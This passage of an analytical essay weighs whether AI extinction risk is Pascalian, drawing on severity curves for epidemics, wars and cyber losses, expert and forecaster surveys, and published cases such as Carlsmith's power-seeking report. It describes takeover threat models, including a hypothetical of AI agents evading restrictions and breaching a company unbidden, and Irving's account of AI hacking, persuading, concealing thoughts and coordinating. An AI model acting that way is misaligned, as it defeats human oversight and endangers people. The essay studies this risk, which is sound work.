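The curves nearly agree at 10 million deaths, where there are six epidemics to compare them with. At a billion deaths, where there are none, the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest. But even the lowest is 2,500 times the one-in-a-million level used earlier as a cautious threshold for a minute probability, so an argument for preparing for such an epidemic is not Pascalian on any of these curves.

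The list itself is a weaker point because it contains only one epidemic, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485. Most records of others are presumably lost. Corral notes that deleting entries at random cannot correct for missing ones. Restricting the list to the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000 barely changes alpha, but that period may have gaps too.

### Wars

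*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The published exponent of 1.53, plus or minus 0.07, describes the probability density. Alpha describes the chance of exceeding a given size, which falls one power more slowly, so alpha is 0.53. Cirillo and Taleb's broader study includes civilian deaths and covers 565 conflicts since AD 1. It gives an alpha of about 0.67, based on the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths.

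In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) calculates that if the pattern of wars has not changed since 1823, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any 100 years. Extending the curve fitted to war deaths as far as 8.2 billion gives each war about a 3-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. At the historical rate of one new war every 1.91 years, that is about 1.7% per century, which is not a tiny probability. But the estimate relies on extending the curve to a death toll about 500 times the largest in the data.

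Extrapolating a curve is safer when researchers know what produces it. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly changes in battle deaths in wars between 1946 and 2008. A war was about as likely to become 10 or even 100 times deadlier the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, which limited their final size, but wars between states did not. Simulations reproduced the historical range of war sizes when wars could escalate, but without escalation the simulated wars never grew large enough.

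This gives some reason to expect larger wars between states than any so far, but it is weaker support for extending the curve to extinction. The evidence on escalation between states comes from only 18 wars, and a war that had killed most of humanity might end before extinction because nobody was left who could organize an army.

Researchers dispute the shape of the curve for wars, as they do for epidemics. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, finds moderate support for a power law but cannot reject a lognormal. Researchers also disagree about whether one curve fits the whole period. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 were large, each killing more than about 26,600 people in battle. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying pattern of wars never changed, and 62% of them contained a lull at least that quiet. In those simulations, the present lull would have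 to last about another century to be good evidence of change. But *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) cites work by Spagat and van Weezel that rejects a constant distribution for some definitions of a large war, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports an identifiable change-point in the same 95 wars. If the curve did change, older wars are a poor guide to future ones.

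### Cyber losses

The newest estimate is for cyberattacks and computer failures. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organizations, and found more than 150. They measured each event by its number of victims because insurance payments don't show the full economic loss, and they adjusted for years with fewer claims.

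The fitted alpha is 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare. A power law passed the test of fit, but a lognormal fitted slightly better, and the difference was too small to choose between them. The uncertainty was measured by refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The largest event in the data is the 2023 thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit. An event 100 times that size would occur every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation across the resamples is 621 years, three times the estimate.

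Henderson and colleagues put the cost of such an event at about $200 billion and conclude that insurers could cope, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which uses monetary losses between 2008 and 2020, is less optimistic. Most of its estimates imply an infinite mean, and it concludes that this could make cyber risk uninsurable. Earlier studies collected in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) put alpha for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which also implies an infinite mean.

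The disagreement is mainly about how far the curve continues. With an alpha of 0.74, each tenfold range of sizes adds 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the range below it, so most of the expected loss comes from the largest possible events. Even if we knew how often a $200 billion loss would occur, we would not know whether a $20 trillion loss is possible. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to cost. The CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 was the most expensive event in the period but ranked third by victims. If costs rise more slowly than the number of victims, the distribution of costs has a thinner tail than the distribution of victims.

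### AI incidents and a model without data

The AI Incident Database is the obvious place to look for a severity record for AI. It contained more than 1,000 cases by 2025, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They include crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring and lending decisions, leaks of personal data and targeted misinformation, and some were near misses.

Fitting a curve to these cases would require measuring a fatal crash and a biased loan decision in the same unit, and knowing which kinds of incident go unreported. Even a good fit would mostly describe what can go wrong with products already on the market. Perrier (2025) refers to a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

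Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from theory instead. The model has a randomly varying control parameter, which might be the computing power used in training or how independently a system can act. The system is stable and the loss is zero as long as the parameter stays below a critical threshold. Above the threshold, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on how far the parameter exceeds it.

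Suppose the parameter exceeds the threshold by d, and the loss is proportional to d^q for some positive q. Then the loss exceeds a level y when d exceeds a multiple of y^(1/q), so:

P(loss > y) = P(d > c × y^(1/q))

If the parameter d has a power-law tail with index a, and the loss grows as d^q, then the loss has a power-law tail with index a/q. In Perrier's worked example, the change in the system's state is proportional to the square root of d. If the loss is the square of that change, it is proportional to d, and its tail is as fat as d's. If d has an upper limit, so does the loss.

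In this version, the jump produces a power law only if the parameter's behaviour already follows one, and Perrier acknowledges that the result depends on a suitable distribution. The proof also assumes that losses become unlimited just above the threshold, which contradicts the worked example, where they start small. Perrier calls the model a toy and does not fit it to data. It shows one way AI losses could have a fat tail, but gives no reason to think they do.

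### Estimating losses from invented scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. Its remedy comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, although no such attack had ever happened.

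Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, again and again:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, working separately from the writers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and begins another.

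In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. Over time, the process should turn events nobody has imagined into events whose risk somebody has at least tried to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because it requires people to turn a vague fear into a scenario with a probability.

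The method can include harms with no precedent, which is an advantage over curve fitting. But there is no record to check the underwriters' numbers against, and an exact story is much less probable than the kind of event it illustrates, since a nerve agent might be released in another city or by another route. The estimate of total risk depends on how well the stories cover all the possibilities, which nobody knows.

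Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss per catastrophe is finite and that a moment generating function gives the other moments. That function is infinite for power laws and lognormals, so the assumption rules out the distributions that fit epidemics, wars and cyber losses. The assumption is reasonable if losses have a cap, such as the total wealth of an economy, but the expected loss may then depend mostly on the cap.

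### Extending a curve or adding a new mechanism

Extending a severity curve means assuming that whatever produced the smaller events can also produce much larger ones. The physicist Didier Sornette uses the name "dragon kings" for extreme events that come from a different process than the smaller ones. Paris, for instance, is much larger than a curve fitted to other French cities would predict, because it grew as the capital of a centralized state.

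Human extinction caused by an AI that escaped human control would be an event of this kind. It would not be a very large car crash or an extremely biased hiring decision. If a share w of incidents came from such a new mechanism, the chance that an incident causes a loss above x would be:

P(loss > x) = (1 − w) × F(x) + w × G(x)

F(x) is the chance that a familiar kind of incident causes a loss above x, and G(x) is the same chance for the new mechanism. A record of familiar incidents can be used to estimate F, but it contains no information about G. It does limit w to some extent. If none of 1,000 independent incidents came from the new mechanism, w is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which would still allow three such events in the next 1,000. And even that limit applies only if future AI systems resemble past ones. (No record that people keep could include human extinction in any case.)

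The incident data would therefore not show that AI is safe from catastrophe if their tail were thin, or that extinction is likely if it were fat. An alpha borrowed from wars or epidemics has the same limitation. Borrowing one makes sense for dangers in which AI worsens a familiar process, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack, although AI might also change how often these occur or how bad they can get. For an AI that takes control away from people, the estimate has to come from other sources, such as experts' stated probabilities or evidence about how AI systems behave.

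Even a small incident could provide evidence of the second sort, for example if AI agents in a security test got around their restrictions and worked together to break into an outside company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

Arguments for AI catastrophe often assume that systems could evade their restrictions and work together towards a goal nobody gave them. A break-in by AI systems acting this way would show that this can happen, at least on a small scale, and so should raise estimates of how likely this new mechanism is. But it would add almost nothing to a severity curve, because a security breach has no clear place on a scale of deaths. An attack on a single company would also be excluded from Henderson and colleagues' data, which include only events with two or more victims.

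## Surveys and forecasts: how large the stated probabilities are

Most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. The median answers for extinction or something comparable this century mostly lie between 0.4% and 10%. Taken at face value, these probabilities are too large to count as Pascalian. But the wording and format of a question can change the answers greatly, and nobody has shown that the respondents can forecast such an event.

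### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round. The survey went to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded (about 15%). Each respondent received one of three versions of the main question at random.

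| Event | Median probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The mean for the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

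Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the question about losing control got the higher median. The three groups were random samples and presumably held similar views, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the median answer.

The question also covers more than extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, and that many researchers seem more concerned about other outcomes. Multiplying 5% by the world's population would therefore overstate the expected deaths.

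Activism is an unlikely explanation of the result, although critics have suspected that people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That last finding also means that many answers were quick guesses about an unfamiliar subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

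Selection clearly matters in some other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of AI Impacts' question from people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

The medians in AI Impacts' surveys stayed at 5% or 10% from 2016 to 2023, and its FAQ lists the 2024 results as coming soon. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on their attitudes to a range of issues. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people contacted for that survey responded.

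### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction as 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2100 figure is 3,800 times the 2030 figure of one in a million, so whether a forecast counts as minute can depend on the period it covers.

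The AI experts' median estimate for 2100 was 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of those experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven participants, about 4% of the total, put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. Among the other answers, the 5th percentile was just under one in a million and the 95th was 37%. So roughly one participant in eleven gave a probability below about one in a million, including those who answered zero. Anyone who gave a tiny but positive probability would need a Pascalian argument to justify spending money on preventing extinction from AI.

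Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a related pattern for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put the risk by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who were worst put it at 7%. But skill at predicting others' answers is weak evidence of being right about AI, since the others may be wrong.

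Forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since been settled is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. The superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to distrust their low forecasts of extinction. However, across the 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on existential risk.

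The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 150 times the second, but even the sceptics' figure is 1,200 times one in a million.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the method and a panel of 339. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers under two assumptions about how far AI progresses by 2030. The table shows them beside the superforecasters' 2022 answers, which are for extinction.

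| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hadshar reports that the 2022 tournament's median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 were 12% among experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The 2026 medians cover almost the same range, so they give no sign of a large change in opinion. But the panels differ, and each 2026 forecast assumes a particular rate of progress. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, also gives an ordinary probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the site's estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage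 points.

The median expert on the 2026 panel also gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, that probability corresponds to about one expected event. The forecasts for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, or about 820 million, by 2050 are 1% and 5%. The expected number of these catastrophes is therefore 19 to 96 times smaller, while the minimum death toll is more than 16 million times larger. A power law could fit both only with an alpha of about 0.2 to 0.3, far below the 0.5 to 0.7 that researchers have estimated for wars. The experts were probably imagining a separate mechanism for the largest catastrophes rather than extending a severity curve from the smaller ones.

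*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) came closer to asking for a severity distribution. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 AI risks and, for each one, divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives the wording of the question and the average answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carried on as before.

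These answers are not enough to estimate a tail index, because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or one of several other harms. The format may also have raised the probabilities, since a respondent who knew nothing and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The results are hard to reconcile with the 2026 panel's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. The panel's forecasts imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The 24 risks overlap and include social harms, which may explain some of the gap.

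### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of format when it surveyed 912 college graduates to compare with its 2022 tournament. The graduates first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to state each risk as "1 in X".

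| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

*A major flaw*, a critique of the institute's later work, points out that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI.

Participants in the follow-up answered in odds instead of percentages and also saw examples that included very small probabilities. Either change could have lowered the answers. Separating their effects would require more groups, such as one that saw the same examples written as percentages.

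The experiment does not show that the lower figures are people's real beliefs. The format may influence the answers, with percentages drawing people towards whole numbers between 1 and 100 and lottery-like odds drawing them towards the millions. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million every 77 years, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, which few participants can have meant to predict.

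The experiment also does not show that AI researchers' 5% would fall in the same way, because the institute tested only the public. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who really thought the chance was 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is unconvincing, since the college graduates' median was also 5% before the format changed. Its better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. If the 5% came from never having considered small probabilities, further thought should have reduced it. The superforecasters' answers also count against the idea that percentages prevent people from expressing tiny probabilities. They gave 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 and still gave 0.38% for 2100.

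If a different format cut the researchers' 5% by a factor of a thousand, it would be 1 in 20,000, still 50 times one in a million. A fall as large as the public's would cut the 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the first premise of the ordinary-probability argument would no longer hold. One of the 2025 panel report's writers replied to *A major flaw* that the panel's surveys included tests of framing. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events.

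### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past cases or by calculating it from a reliable theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would destroy global agriculture. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar cases and no such theory, so they rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

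A good record on other questions cannot fill the gap, they argue, because scoring rules hardly detect people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

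A better-designed test needs far fewer questions. If both forecasters answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 are enough. If every question is also about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general. But they still couldn't show that skill at such questions carries over to forecasting AI extinction, and this is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

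The stated probabilities may be too high. One reason is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Another is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

The essay criticizes two arguments for giving AI risk priority. One counts all future generations and so makes extinction almost infinitely bad, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. The other counts only people alive today, since even a 1% risk to billions of lives would call for drastic policies. Their criticism of the probability estimates mainly affects this second argument, which relies on ordinary probabilities rather than tiny ones. They accept its form, writing that a 10% chance over a few decades would obviously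 make the risk of extinction from AI a top priority for society, but they do not believe that anyone has good grounds for the 10%.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies that numerical forecasts help hold people accountable for their predictions about AI, and that governments can use such forecasts alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, because they support forecasts of AI's technical progress and economic effects, and Narayanan later helped write *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. AI Impacts adds that every policy, including doing nothing, depends on some guess about the future.

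Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also want policies that work well if the risk is high. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would limit people's freedom. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a modest precaution, but not to assume that the risk is low.

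### What an unreliable number implies

Doubt about an estimate does not make the probability tiny, and it can do the opposite. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. To allow for error, the calculation needs a second term:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

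Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure. Ord and his co-authors applied this reasoning to calculations that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was safe. It also applies to anyone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI below one in a million. They need an argument for that figure that is almost certainly sound, and showing that surveys are unreliable is not enough.

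The formula does not establish 5% either, because the 1% in the example is a guess. Someone free to choose that number could make almost any harmless activity look dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that no model can estimate the risk that remains if the model is wrong.

The surveys therefore give the ordinary-probability argument limited support. They show that its first premise is a common view among people who study AI and that many superforecasters hold a weaker version of it, but they cannot show which of the stated probabilities is right. The argument is safest for measures that are worthwhile at both 0.4% and 5%, because the choice between experts' and superforecasters' estimates then makes no difference. A measure that is worthwhile only at 5% depends on an estimate that might halve if the survey question were worded differently.

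None of these figures is an estimate of how much any measure would lower the risk, which the argument's third premise requires. It is also unclear how much effort to prevent a catastrophe the forecasters assumed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that this assumption is easy to specify for asteroids, where forecasters can ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

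The surveys add opinions about severity to the fat-tail argument, but no observed losses from which to estimate a tail. They don't strengthen the Pascalian argument, which requires only a probability above zero. That argument would become relevant if better methods of questioning lowered most answers to one in many millions, as they did with the public's answers.

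## Published cases: which argument AI risk authors make

The argument behind a published case for AI risk is easier to identify than the argument behind a survey answer. Authors have to explain what could go wrong and why anyone should act on it, while survey respondents only have to give a number.

Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), two of the best-known cases, cover every threat to humanity's future, including AI. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines AI alone. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a one-sentence statement about extinction that hundreds of scientists and public figures signed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving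 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ways that AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone.

The newest cases come from people who have worked on AI safety or at AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the warning and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Irving published his essay in TIME the following month.

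| Case | Stated probability | Stakes counted | Severity distribution for AI | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10–20% this century, from all causes | Future generations, up to 10⁵² lives | None | Existential risks in general |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 10 from AI within 100 years | Humanity's long-term potential | None | AI systems take control of the future |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% by 2070, later over 10% | The future of civilization | None | AI systems with faulty objectives seek power |
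| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | None | Human extinction | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Everyone alive | None | Training produces goals that nobody chose |
| Critch and Tsimerman, 2025 | None | All or almost all people alive | None | Five pathways, with and without intent to kill |
| Coxon, 2026 | "A strong chance" | Everyone alive | None | Companies race to build systems that can hack and gain power |
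| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | Everyone alive | None | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Everyone alive | None | Hacking, persuasion, concealment and coordination |

Every percentage in the table is 5% or higher. Bostrom's paper includes tiny probabilities, but they are amounts by which an action might reduce the risk, not estimates of the risk itself.

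### Bostrom's Pascalian passage

Besides his calculation with 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, Bostrom makes a second one that also counts minds running on computers, which raises the number of future lives to 10⁵². Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" has 100 billion times the value of saving a billion lives.

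His own figures give 10³⁰ lives, which is a hundredth of 10⁵² multiplied by a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰. The printed result, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10²⁰, so it is too low by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would invalidate an ordinary cost estimate, but it doesn't affect the conclusion here, because either number is larger than anything else a person could weigh against it. This is a good reason to distrust the method, because if an error of that size in one direction makes no difference, readers have little reason to check for errors in the other.

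Bostrom is cautious about the conclusion, writing only that one might argue from these figures that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good. He also knew the main objection, since he had published his dialogue about Pascal and the mugger four years earlier.

Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk does not depend on the passage. He also writes that people who have studied the subject typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%. If the risk is 10%, removing one hundredth of that risk would save an expected 8.2 million of the people now alive. Critics can fairly cite the passage as a Pascalian calculation published by a serious philosopher, but to refute the paper's case they would also have to dispute the 10–20% estimate.

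### Yudkowsky's disavowal

Yudkowsky objects when people use his own puzzle, Pascal's mugging, to argue against work on AI. In *Pascal's Muggle* he complains that people now apply the phrase to any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not its probability is low, which makes him "regret having ever invented the term". He thinks Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, and that high stakes alone don't indicate a fallacy.

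In another essay he writes that he will "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He argues that several technologies now in prospect could decide humanity's future, so anyone who finds a project with only a tiny chance of making a difference should be able to find another with a larger chance of an equally great effect. This lets him avoid relying on tiny probabilities without adopting a rule that ignores them, which would bring its own problems. But the argument depends on which projects are available, and if all of them had only a tiny chance of making a difference, he would have to choose between Pascalian reasoning and giving up.

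That problem is relevant to his book with Soares, because when catastrophe is very likely, prevention can have little effect on the risk. If extinction were 99.9999999% certain whatever anyone did, no programme could lower the risk by more than one in a billion. The book avoids this because its central claim is conditional. It says that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods. People could therefore survive by not building one, and the case for trying to prevent it is Pascalian only if the chance of success is tiny.

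### How Carlsmith reaches 5%

Most published figures are overall judgements. Carlsmith instead divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
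| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

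Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 5.1%. No step has a probability below 40%, so none resembles Pascal's wager. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to dispute particular premises, which can change the result a lot. When Carlsmith substitutes low and high estimates, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, a year after publication, he raised it to over 10%.

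Carlsmith describes several ways that multiplying the probabilities of his premises could mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. They may also fail to imagine how much the truth of one premise would change their view of the next. He tried a version with three premises, which gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. But this only weakly confirms his original estimate, because he had already grown used to his six premises. He adds that he mostly discusses the subject with people who worry about it.

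His fourth and fifth premises resemble two points on a severity curve. By his figures, power-seeking AI has a 13.5% chance of doing more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070, and 40% of those cases end with humanity losing power. Suppose that outcome counts as a loss of $1 quadrillion, a thousand times as large. Under a power law with the alpha of 0.53 that Clauset and colleagues found for wars, only 2.6% of disasters above $1 trillion would reach $1 quadrillion. For 40% to reach it, alpha would have to be about 0.13.

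Carlsmith gives a reason to expect more escalation than such a curve predicts. Nuclear contamination is hard to contain but has no goals, whereas an AI system that sought power would plan around the people trying to stop it. If he is wrong about this and the curve for wars applies, his total falls from 5.1% to about 0.3%, which is still more than 3,000 times one in a million.

Carlsmith also suggests that smaller AI failures might limit escalation by leading to recalls, new laws or international agreements before a larger failure occurred, much as serious accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. In his account, one event can therefore change the odds of the next, unlike in a simple severity distribution.

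In the outcome his report considers, people could permanently lose power but stay alive, so it is not quite the same as extinction. He calls it an existential catastrophe because of what it does to civilization's future, but he never multiplies by a number of future lives. He also doesn't discuss which measures would reduce the risk. His report supports the first premise of the ordinary-probability argument but doesn't argue for the other two.

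### Warnings from AI researchers

Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He uses 50% as a rough figure to express his view that several basic debates about AI are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

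A figure of 50% can mean that someone has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Ignorance is a poor basis for it, because people who know nothing about three competing predictions cannot give each of them 50%. Irving offers some evidence about what future systems could do. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he argues that an AI system could kill everyone if it could hack into computers and move between them, persuade people to act for it, hide its thoughts, and coordinate with other systems. He thinks AI companies already train for skills very close to these. Whether future systems would kill everyone depends on their motivations and on how people respond, which Irving treats as separate questions.

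Coxon's resignation statement gives no numerical probability of catastrophe, at least in the passages that news reports quote. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. By Stanciuc's account, Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though not fake, and says researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He came closest to giving a probability when he told the BBC that there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" unless AI development slows down, a remark repeated in LaBossiere's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026).

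Hubinger gave the figure of over 10% that many people associate with the resignation. He replied the next day that Coxon was right, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

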